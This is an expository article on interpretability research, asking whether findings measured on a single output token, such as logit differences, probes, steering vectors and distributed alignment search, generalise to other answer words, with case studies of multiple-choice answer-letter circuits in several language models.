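# Whether interpretability findings from one output token generalise to other outputs

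## What an output token is and why one may not be enough

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every item in a fixed vocabulary. The software running the model then picks an item, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its text, and much of this research studies a single step. For example, to find out how a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a researcher may end the prompt with "This movie is", compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word, and look for the part of the computation that makes one more probable than the other.

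People like this setup because it reduces a question about a complicated network to a question about one number. But the part of the network they find may hold the model's estimate of how favourable the review is, or it may only raise the score of the word "great". A researcher who measures only those two words cannot tell which.

### From the last vector to a score for every token

Tokens are the items in a model's vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one, and models differ in how they split text. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for exploring models. An output token is the token whose probability a study measures, and an output word is the word that one or more output tokens spell.

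An edit that affects only one output token may not change the whole output as intended. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to make models call a different software tool by editing the model's internal state in the last layer, at the last position of the prompt. Four of their fifteen tools had names beginning with "get", and in eight models no edit turned a call to one of these into a call to another. The edit could change only the first token of the name, which was "get" for all four tools, and the model then completed the name from the unedited prompt.

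*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) details the usual description of how a model computes the scores, which centres on the residual stream. The model (a transformer, the standard design) turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an update and adds it to them, so the vector at any position is the sum of the token's initial vector and all the updates added there so far. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. The symbol $h$ denotes the vector at the last position after the last layer.

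The unembedding is a matrix with one row $u_t$ for every token $t$, each row as long as $h$. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product $u_t \cdot h$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ the total cancels:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{(u_a - u_b)\cdot h}$$

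The exponent is the logit difference, the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$. At 0 the two tokens are equally likely, and at 3 the first is about 20 times as likely as the second. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a single logit means little by itself and researchers prefer differences. (A difference has its own blind spot. It can rise while both words remain too improbable for the model ever to write them.)

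### The methods, and what researchers fit them to

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measures the change in output. An activation is any vector the model computes while processing a prompt. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt with one vector, at one layer and position, taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", replacing that vector was enough to change the answer. Patching a whole activation involves no training, and the output tokens are used only to measure its effect.

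A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they collect activations from favourable and unfavourable reviews, label each one, and fit a function, often a linear one, that predicts the label. The training doesn't use the model's answers, so a probe's accuracy shows only a correlation between the activations and the labels. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, it gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions.

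Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that swapping it between two runs produces a chosen output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it because a variable need not sit in particular neurons; it may lie along some oblique direction that many neurons share. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher starts from a hypothesis, say that the model holds a variable for sentiment, and takes a base prompt and a source prompt. The swap changes the base activation to

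$$h_{\text{base}} + PP^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. The hypothesis dictates what the model ought to answer after the swap, and gradient descent adjusts $P$ to make that answer more probable while the model's own weights stay frozen. So DAS learns from the scores of output tokens directly.

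A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. It is usually the difference between the mean activations for two sets of examples. For instance, Wu and colleagues averaged the activations from two or three requests per tool and subtracted one tool's average from another's. This method needs only activations and class labels. But in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, so these vectors depend on what the model writes.

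*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) sorts methods by what their training rewards. Probes and mean differences are computed without regard to the effect of the intervention, whereas DAS with its usual loss keeps rewarding a larger effect on the chosen answer. For the question of output words, this division is more useful than the textbook one, which groups linear probes with DAS as supervised methods. But probes and mean differences can still pick up a specific output word. If the model is about to write "great" after every favourable review in the training set, the activation at the last position already contains its preparation for that word, and so does an average over those activations.

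### Two directions that one pair of words cannot tell apart

Suppose an intervention adds a vector $d$ to the last activation $h$. Leaving aside a normalisation step that comes just before the unembedding, the score of every token $t$ changes by $u_t \cdot d$, and the logit difference between $a$ and $b$ changes by

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot d.$$

The formula no longer depends on the prompt or on sentiment. The measured effect of $d$ depends only on how $d$ aligns with the difference between two rows of a matrix, whatever role $d$ plays in the rest of the network.

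We can show the difficulty with a model whose activations have only two numbers. Its unembedding rows are (1, 1) for "great", (−1, −1) for "terrible", (1, 0) for "good" and (−1, 0) for "bad". Increasing the first number in the activation raises the logits of "great" and "good" and lowers those of "terrible" and "bad". Increasing the second raises the logit of "great" and lowers that of "terrible", but doesn't affect "good" or "bad". We start from $h$ = (0.5, 0) and try two interventions, $d_1$ = (1, 0) and $d_2$ = (0, 1).

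| Last activation | "great" | "terrible" | Logit difference | "good" | "bad" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), no intervention | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0), after adding $d_1$ | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| (0.5, 1), after adding $d_2$ | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

On "great" against "terrible" the two interventions are identical to the last decimal. Only $d_1$ does anything to "good" against "bad".

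Among vectors of length 1, a method that trains on the first pair would choose roughly (0.71, 0.71) rather than $d_1$ or $d_2$. This vector raises "great" over "terrible" the most because it points along the difference between their rows, (2, 2). It raises "great" over "terrible" by 2.83, compared with 2 for each of $d_1$ and $d_2$, but it raises "good" over "bad" by only 1.41. The method uses the word-specific number because doing so improves its result on the training pair, and nothing in its objective penalises this.

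If the row differences of all favourable–unfavourable pairs were exactly parallel, one pair would be enough, because any direction that moved it would move the rest in proportion. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept's direction as the one shared by the row differences of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, comparing each pair's row difference with the average of the other pairs, using a measure of alignment derived from the spread of the unembedding rows. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the pairs aligned with their average substantially better than random word pairs did.

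So a shared direction often exists, and it can change a model's output. When Park and colleagues added their male-to-female direction to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". At the highest strength, "lady", "woman" and "women" were also in the top five. But the differences between paired words line up only approximately. The remainder of each pair's difference corresponds to the second number in the toy model, and it can lie along many other directions because the vectors have thousands of entries.

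Normalisation complicates the formula but does not solve the problem. Most models rescale $h$ to a standard size before the unembedding, so the exact effect of $d$ also depends somewhat on $h$ and on the length of $d$. For tasks that always contrast the same two answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the direction in which the logit difference rises fastest is almost exactly the same on every prompt. They treat Gemma-2 separately because it also compresses large scores with a cap, and the linear approximation was less accurate for that model.

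### Interventions in earlier layers

Move the intervention to an earlier layer and the formula gains a term. The vector $d$ stays in the residual stream, because later layers only add to it, but those layers also read the altered activation and write something different from before. If $r$ is the total change in what they write at the last position, the logit difference changes by

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot(d + r).$$

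The term $r$ depends on the prompt, so a variable for sentiment, if the model has one, could raise the score of "great" after one prompt and of "Yes" after another. If the researcher adds $d$ at an earlier position in the prompt, only $r$ changes the final scores, because $d$ itself never reaches them.

Wu and colleagues measured how closely a steering vector's effect depends on a particular word at different layers. At each layer, they compared their steering vector with one built only to raise the score of the target tool's name. At the last layer, the steering vector behaved much like a bias on the name's first token. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, it switched more tool calls than the score-raising vector did. They then removed the steering vector's components along the output weights of the fifteen tool names. In the middle layers where its advantage had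 been largest, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches still occurred, but at the last layer at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched.

Haim and McNamee (2026) found similar evidence in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, where they asked three models which month comes a given number of months after another. Shifting the activations of the starting month or the interval changed the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting the activations at the last position, along differences between prompts that the models answered with different months, changed it in roughly the last third. Because the interventions differed in both position and depth, the experiment does not separate the two factors. Still, it suggests that a finding is most likely to be about the answer word when it comes from late layers at the last position.

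Even an intervention halfway through the network may well work by favouring certain tokens at the end. In the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at the last layer mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first token of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt gave the unsteered model about three-quarters of the same gain in accuracy. Vectors trained at earlier layers worked by other mechanisms, and the shifts they caused in the final activation differed greatly from the last-layer vector. Yet those shifts were similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between any two of the earlier layers (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). The vectors at most layers therefore changed the input to the unembedding in a similar way.

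### Three claims and three tests

When an intervention changes the relative probability of "great" and "terrible", researchers may make any of three claims. The token claim is that the intervention has this effect on these two tokens in similar prompts, which the measurement itself establishes. The family claim is that the intervention also shifts a whole set of answer words with related meanings, such as "good" against "bad" and "wonderful" against "awful". The variable claim is that the model keeps an internal estimate of sentiment and uses it to produce whatever answer the prompt calls for.

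The second claim does not establish the third, though people easily infer one from the other. In the toy model, $d_1$ moves both pairs of words, but it acts on the last activation, after all computation has finished, so it shows only that the four rows of the unembedding have something in common. The pairs that Park and colleagues use have a similar limit, because their formalism assumes that the output word reveals the value of the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises the method for covering only two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. In many answers, the word alone does not reveal the concept's value. "Yes" means a favourable review if the question was "Is this review positive?" and an unfavourable one if the question was "Is this review negative?". A direction for sentiment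 should raise "Yes" after the first question and lower it after the second, while a direction for the word "Yes" raises it after both.

A frozen test keeps a learned probe, subspace or vector fixed and changes only the output words. Using new words from the same family tests the family claim, and $d_1$ would pass this test while $d_2$ would fail. Testing the variable claim requires answers whose unembeddings are not obviously similar to those of the old ones. One option is to use answer labels, which are tokens such as A, B, 1 or 2 that stand for an option by convention and have no meaning of their own. Swapping which label stands for "favourable" also reveals whether a vector always raises A. A probe produces no words, so the researcher instead changes the words in which the prompt asks for the answer and checks whether the old probe still reads the property. Success in a frozen test is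 easier to interpret than failure, because new answer words often require a new prompt, and the vector may have stopped working because of the prompt. The strength of the evidence from either outcome also depends on which words the researcher picks, and how many.

A refitted test trains the probe, subspace or vector again with different output words, to see whether the method works for those words at the same place in the network. Someone who had found $d_2$ for "great" and "terrible" could retrain on "good" and "bad", get (1, 0), and report success on both pairs, even though the two vectors have nothing in common. A refitted test therefore supports several token claims, plus the claim that this layer and position can influence answers in several vocabularies, but it cannot show that the same variable is used for all of them. It also gives a maximum effect to compare with the frozen test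 result. The trained vector (0.71, 0.71) moved "good" against "bad" by 1.41, and a vector of the same length refitted to that pair moves it by 2, so about 70 per cent of the possible effect carried over.

Another worry is that the method could have produced the result with little help from the model. The control task tests for this by running the same training procedure with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced it for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The second probe learned the random tags almost as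 well as the real ones, so its accuracy on the real task could owe little to ELMo.

For DAS, the corresponding control trains a subspace to produce answers unrelated to the prompt, such as "dog" and "give". Geiger and colleagues ran a related check in their original paper, on networks with random weights that performed at chance. In small networks, DAS produced the outputs it was trained for no more often than chance. It began to succeed once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems to me a generous reading of the results from the larger networks, and current language models are larger still.

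A high score on a control task weakens all three claims, because the method could have reached much of its result even if the model had no such structure. A low score does not show which of the three is right, because a method that fails on arbitrary labels can still return a direction like $d_2$, which only raises "great" over "terrible".

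## Multiple-choice letters: from A, B, C and D to other labels

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to change the output word while leaving almost everything else the same. The capital of France is Paris whether the option "Paris" is labelled B, Z or 2. To answer, a model must work out which option is correct and then output its label. Researchers normally measure only the score of one letter against the others. A component found this way may carry the content of the answer, its slot (its place in the list, regardless of label) or the letter itself. In ordinary prompts the first slot is always A and the second always B, so researchers need prompts with other labels to distinguish slot from letter.

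The most detailed early case is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), which examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Naming the right letter proved to be a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, which is about chance, but scored 32 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the texts of the options. The large model scored 68 per cent by letter and 65 per cent by text.

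### The heads that write the letter

An attention head computes a query vector at the position where the model is about to answer, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax to turn the results into attention weights. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies.

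To find the heads that matter, Lieberum and colleagues used the fact that the last vector is a sum. The score of a letter is then also a sum, with one term for each head and each feed-forward block. If a component writes the vector $f$ at the last position, its net contribution to the correct letter $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\left(u_t\cdot f-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s\in\{A,B,C,D\}}u_s\cdot f\right),$$

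where the $u$'s are unembedding rows and RMS is the size by which the model normalises the last vector. They averaged this over 128 prompts. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions: 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks. Patching all 45 at once, from a prompt with a different right answer, recovered most of the model's accuracy on that other prompt's answer. (Single components were less tidy. The two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched alone, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.)

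The formula contains the unembedding rows of A, B, C and D, so the search can find only components that write those letters. A head that wrote only digits would barely show up in the results.

The 32 heads fell into four rough groups according to where they attended from the last position. Some spread their attention evenly over all four labels, some attended mostly to one fixed letter, and some attended to the last few tokens and seemed to amplify what was already there. The "correct letter" heads attended to the label of the right option, and were the ones that could implement a general method. Most of the feed-forward blocks were also specialised. They contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and otherwise had little effect or even a harmful one.

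A correct-letter head attends to the label and not to the text of the option. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the vector at "B" cannot contain anything about the words that follow it. The information that B is right must therefore reach the head mainly through the query. Lieberum and colleagues traced part of this information to a head in layer 24 that attends to the text of the correct option and copies information from it to the last position, where the correct-letter heads use it to form their queries. They present their findings on this earlier part of the circuit as preliminary.

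### Four labels in three dimensions

What do these queries and keys represent? The researchers collected them from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average over all prompts and a remainder specific to the case, $q=\bar q+\delta_q$ and $k=\bar k+\delta_k$. The dot product that controls attention then has four terms:

$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta_q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta_k+\delta_q\cdot\delta_k.$$

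The terms with $\bar k$ are the same for all four labels and cannot favour one over another. In practice only the last term contained much information about which label was right. So they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the remainders varied most, and kept the top three.

Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variance in each head. To test whether the rest mattered, the researchers reduced the queries and keys from one prompt to these three directions, computed attention from them, and patched it into the run on another prompt. This patch worked as well as one computed from the full vectors. When plotted, the keys of the strongest head formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed towards the matching corner.

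Any four equally common categories could produce this shape. Subtracting the common mean from four average vectors leaves remainders that add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others and all four fit in three dimensions. Clusters for the letters A, B, C and D would therefore look just like clusters for "first", "second", "third" and "fourth". The researchers guessed that the subspace encodes the answer's position, and they had to change the labels to test this.

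### What happened to the subspace with new labels

In a frozen test, Lieberum and colleagues kept the subspace they had fitted on A to D and changed the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence, or replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons, made no significant difference. Changing the labels to random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, did make a significant difference. The compressed attention had done as well as the full attention with A to D, but with random letters it recovered only between a third and a half of the loss (the negative log probability of the correct label). So only part of the subspace works for letters other than A, B, C and D.

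The test with 1, 2, 3 and 4 is much harder to interpret, because Chinchilla did the task poorly with those labels and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute. In an informal check, the values at the numbers seemed intact, but the heads barely attended to them. If the model no longer uses these heads, the test cannot show whether the frozen subspace taken from them would work for numbers. The prompt also differed in more than its labels. The tokeniser treats "(1)" as a single token, so the researchers wrote "1:" instead, reworded the cue before the answer and added up the probabilities of several spellings, including the word "one".

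With new labels, the key vectors for the second option still pointed in nearly the same direction as the old keys for B, and the query vectors mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the matching direction. But both the keys and the queries were closer to the mean. The projections were largest for A to D, smaller for random letters and smallest for numbers.

The lengths of the query and key vectors matter because attention depends exponentially on their dot product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dot product for the right label exceeds that for each of the three others by 4. The right label then gets 95 per cent of the attention among the four labels. If the query and the keys both shrink to half their length, the lead falls from 4 to 1, and the right label's share falls to 48 per cent. A head can therefore keep the right direction for "second item" and still copy a mixture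 of labels.

The compressed values failed completely on new labels. The head's values supply the letter that it writes, and the three directions came from the values of A, B, C and D. Projecting the value of "O" onto them removes most of what distinguishes O from other tokens and leaves only a combination of directions that the head uses to write the original four letters. Lieberum and colleagues expected this, since the values of the old and new labels could overlap only by coincidence. They add that the heads may be unable to write some labels at all, because everything they copy must pass through a matrix of rank 128.

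They summarised the mechanism as a short program with keys named `item_nums`, a query named `correct_item_num` and values named `token_identities`. The name for the values fits well, but "item number" is only partly right. The researchers say that the head represents the second item differently depending on whether its label is B, Y or 2, and that this would matter for an odd list such as 1, 2, C, D. They offer two explanations for the dependence on letters. The subspace may mix the item's place in the list with the identity of the token, or the model may have a real counter that works best on the lists most common in its training data. They could partly rule out a third explanation, that the heads encode absolute positions in the text, because the patched prompts differed in length.

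### Smaller models, and a late switch of letters

Chinchilla is a closed model, so the next detailed study, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), used open ones. It first checked which models could answer multiple-choice questions reliably enough to be worth analysing. Each question had two options and appeared in four versions, labelled A and B or C and D, with the right answer first or second. A model passed if its accuracy averaged at least 70 per cent with both pairs of labels on each of three datasets.

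This check matters because it catches models that favour one letter. One version of the Olmo model, tested on sentence completions, was right 99.5 per cent of the time when the answer was A and 5.9 per cent when it was B. Someone who used only prompts where A was correct would think the model almost perfect, and might mistake its bias for reasoning. Wiegreffe and colleagues concentrated on Olmo-7B-SFT and Llama-2-13B-Chat, which passed the check.

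They then patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, between versions of the same question that had different correct labels. When both versions used the labels A and B, patching changed Olmo's answer at layer 21 of 32 and Llama's gradually over layers 15 to 21 of 40. They also projected intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary by multiplying them by the unembedding, as if the model ended at that layer. The letters became visible in these projections a few layers after patching first had a causal effect.

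Wiegreffe and colleagues also found 13 individual heads and feed-forward blocks in Olmo that gave noticeably more probability to one letter than to the other. Three always favoured A and four always favoured B, although more weakly when the other letter was the answer. Three favoured whichever letter the model went on to output, like Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, and three were weakly active, and only when the answer was B. A measurement of A against B picks up all 13, but seven of them always favour the same letter and have no obvious use in a list labelled C and D.

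When the labels were C and D, Olmo's projected vectors first gave probability to A and B, which were not among the available labels, and then switched abruptly to C or D at layer 30. Patching from a C/D prompt into an A/B prompt was consistent with this. At layers 21 to 29 it only narrowed the gap between A and B, but at layer 30 it made the model output C. Llama-2-13B-Chat promoted C and D without first promoting A and B.

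In the published version of their paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues used four answer options, newer models and more sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X, O/E/B/P and 1/2/3/4). With both sets of random letters, the models again assigned probability to A to D before switching late to the labels in the prompt, at layer 29 in Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and layer 23 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With numbers, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible throughout. So whether a model first assigns probability to A to D depends on how familiar the labels are as well as on the model.

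In that version, when the two prompts had the same labels but the right answer was in a different slot, patching Olmo identified layer 24 as decisive. When the right answer stayed in its slot and only the labels changed, from letters to numbers, layer 29 was also key. The paper suggests in a footnote that layer 24 encodes the slot and layer 29 encodes the token in that slot.

This offers another explanation for why the projection shows "A" for prompts without an A. If the model learned to represent "first slot" mostly from lists that begin with A, that representation may lie close to the unembedding row for A. The projection would then display it as "A" even if the model were not preparing to write that letter. More generally, the middle layers would be encoding slots, using representations similar to those of the original letters. The partial success of Chinchilla's subspace is consistent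 with this explanation, though neither experiment tests it directly.

### Finding the slot, then fetching its label

In the general form of this account, the model finds an identifier and then retrieves what belongs to it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, study this process in a simple task built around a mechanism first described by Feng and Steinhardt. The input is a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct continuation is "tall". The model attaches one identifier to both "Alice" and "friendly" and another to both "Bob" and "tall". To answer, it looks up the identifier of "Bob" and retrieves the attribute with the same identifier. In a multiple-choice list, the slot can serve as the identifier shared by the text "Paris" and the label "B", and the lookup need not depend on which label is used.

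Whether a network learned such a mechanism depended on its training data. In a second task, Li and Webb trained small networks to complete patterns of the form X Y X or X Y Y with arbitrary tokens. To test for an abstract representation, they replaced the internal vector for one role with the vector for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. It did so in 98 per cent of cases when any token could fill either role in training, but almost never when each token always filled the same role, although those networks completed familiar patterns just as accurately.

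Ordinary multiple-choice lists have the same imbalance, since A is nearly always first. A model trained on them rarely needs to distinguish "A" from "first", which may be why the subspace in Chinchilla was partly tied to the letters A, B, C and D. This is only an analogy, because Li and Webb's networks were small, were trained from scratch, and did not develop the retrieval heads that other researchers have reported in large pretrained models.

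Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) also provide direct evidence from larger models in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to identify the winner among four options from the residual stream at two places, the line break after the last option and the words "Answer: (" that follow it. In the training prompts the labels ran from A to D in order, so a probe could succeed by reading either the option's position or its letter. They then froze the probes and shuffled the labels among the options while leaving the texts in place, so a correct second option might now carry the label D.

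The two positions gave opposite results. After the last option, the frozen probes still identified the winning slot in the middle layers, but their accuracy at predicting its new letter collapsed. At the answer cue, they predicted the new letter almost perfectly in the late layers but failed to identify the slot. It looks as if the model selects a slot once it has processed the options and finds the matching letter just before writing it. Wong and colleagues report that patching along probe directions also supports this account. This is a very clean frozen test because the prompt changes so little. However, it only reshuffles the old letters, so it can't show whether the late probe would work with new labels such as Q or 3.

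The benchmark MIB turns the distinction into a causal test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write down a hypothesis with two variables. One stores the order of the correct option, a number from 1 to 4, and the other stores the answer token that the model retrieves with that number. The benchmark includes pairs of prompts that differ in both respects, so that swapping one variable predicts a different output from swapping the other. For example, take these two prompts:

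| | Labels | Correct slot | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | A, B, C, D | second | B |
| Source prompt | Q, Z, R, X | fourth | X |
| Base prompt with the source's order | A, B, C, D | fourth | D |
| Base prompt with the source's answer token | A, B, C, D | second | X |

Neither original run outputs D, so a vector that only raises the source's answer could not produce it. An intervention that does produce D has moved the slot, and the model has then retrieved the base prompt's own label for that slot.

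Mueller and colleagues tried several methods of locating the variables, including DAS, at the last position and at the position of the correct label. The scores are the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. These are for simple questions about colours:

| Model | Order, DAS | Order, whole vector | Answer token, DAS | Answer token, whole vector |
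|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 94 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 86 (95) | 35 (99) |

The perfect scores for the whole vector in the answer-token column are guaranteed, because replacing everything at the last position after the last layer makes the model output what the other run did. The order columns are more informative, because a subspace can only score well there if it leads to whichever letter is in the slot, perhaps D in one prompt and Z in another. The benchmark randomises the letters, so a direction tied to one letter does not score well. DAS found good subspaces for order in all three models, and on school science questions its best layers reached 88 per cent for Gemma and 84 per cent for Llama.

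These numbers support the claim that the slot is a separate variable that the models use. But the colour set has only about 100 training examples, and the benchmark leaves out every prompt the model gets wrong, so the result describes the model only when it handles the labels correctly.

### The same heads in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds heads much like Chinchilla's in current open models, but most of it still labels the options A to D. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) study why a misleading passage makes a model abandon a correct answer. In Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, the effect depends mostly on a few middle-layer heads that copy whichever option they attend to. The main head's outputs in Llama-3 form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and three directions explain 85 per cent of the variance. When persuasion succeeds, the head's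 output jumps from the corner for the right answer to the corner for the wrong one.

The copying is very precise. When Sun and colleagues passed the average vector of each option's tokens through the head's value and output matrices, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with what the head writes for that option. But the answers requested are letters from A to D, so the corner for "B" could just as well stand for "second". As with Chinchilla's tetrahedron, the geometry alone doesn't show whether this mechanism would handle other labels.

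The online post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* kept the letters but put the question after the options in prompts for Llama 3 models. In this order, the model can't mark an option as correct while processing it, because it hasn't yet processed the question. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 92 per cent of simple science questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent when the question came first. In three combinations of model and task, nearly the same heads contributed to the answer in both formats. The post concludes that marking options as correct cannot be the main mechanism.

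Wong and colleagues found something like such a mark. A probe they trained on science questions, at the line break after each option, picked out the right option in every colour question without retraining. I don't think the two results conflict. The post ranks heads by what they add directly to the final score, so its list is largely heads that write the label. Those heads could well be the same however the model found the slot, and the post says that its method misses indirect effects. If so, its result supports the two-step account, because the last step stays the same when the earlier one has to change.

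How strongly the heads attend to labels also seems to vary with the labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, compares sets of option labels. It reports that certain heads copy the chosen label, and that these heads attend more decisively to one label when the label set is one on which models score higher. That matches the informal finding about Chinchilla and numbers, where the labels were available to copy but the heads hardly attended to them. The evidence is a correlation across label sets, so it doesn't show that weak attention causes the errors.

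The least encouraging result is from Gemma 3. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a large dictionary. They searched for features that predict and cause wrong answers, using three prompt formats and several option orders. To avoid features that only track the format, they excluded those whose activity depended strongly on the correct answer's letter, the prompt template, the option order or properties of the text.

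Intervening on the surviving features changed the gap between the correct letter's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. The change was larger than with random features when the intervention was on the question or the options. But the interventions rarely changed the answer, and the direction of the effect was not consistent across formats or option orders. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than a general mechanism of error.

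This may be partly because their screen tests whether a feature is active more often when, say, A is correct, but not whether the feature makes the model more likely to answer A. A feature could be equally active for all four answers and raise the probability of A each time, which would help when A is correct and hurt when the correct answer moves to another letter. The next step of their selection even favours features that point along the difference between two letters' unembedding rows. Nobody has shown that such features explain the result, but repeating the interventions with labels such as Q, Z, R and X would be a simple test.

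The paper also applies its screen to features chosen by an earlier method for detecting false answers, and 95.5 per cent of them fail. This is less bad than it sounds because the screen is easy to fail. Its four scores are percentiles, and a feature fails if any of them exceeds 0.80. If the scores were independent, about 59 per cent of all features would fail in any one setting.

### Which step should survive a change of label

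An intervention on the slot, unlike one on the fetched token, should carry over to new labels. A subspace or vector that acts before the label reaches the last position can change which label the model fetches, so it should move the answer from Q to Z as readily as from A to B. In Olmo, this would mean intervening at around layer 24, not after layer 29. The researcher must score Q and Z in the new prompt, because a measurement that still compares A with B may show no effect even if the slot intervention works perfectly.

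Patching a head's attention should also transfer to new labels, because it changes where the head copies from and leaves the copying to the model. A compressed set of values fitted on A to D should fail on new labels, as it did in Chinchilla, and so should a direction from the last layers that raises B over A. The head's full values can contain whatever label is in the prompt, so the head may still copy new labels even though a subspace fitted to its old outputs does not work for them.

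The slot step will probably transfer only in part when the labels are unusual. With random letters, Chinchilla's queries and keys kept roughly the same direction but became shorter, so a weak result in a frozen test could mean that the intervention is correct but too small. Lieberum and colleagues did not try scaling the vectors up. If the model can do the task with the new labels, scaling would help show whether the slot code is weaker or has changed direction.

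An intervention that works with every new label may still act only on the position of the answer. If it makes the model choose the second option, the model will select "grey" in one prompt and "brown" in the next, whether or not that answer is right. To test whether the intervention depends on the content of the answer, researchers have to shuffle the options as well as relabel them.

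## Training a subspace to produce unrelated words

DAS did well on the multiple-choice benchmark, where the labels change from prompt to prompt, so always producing the same letter would score poorly. Most DAS studies instead train a subspace on a single pair of answer words and report how strongly it affects that pair. But gradient descent may be able to produce a large effect for almost any pair. One way to test this is to train the subspace to produce words unrelated to the prompt.

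The idea comes from work on probes. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. In one of their tasks, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly chose whether each vocabulary word would attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and kept that choice for every occurrence of the word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

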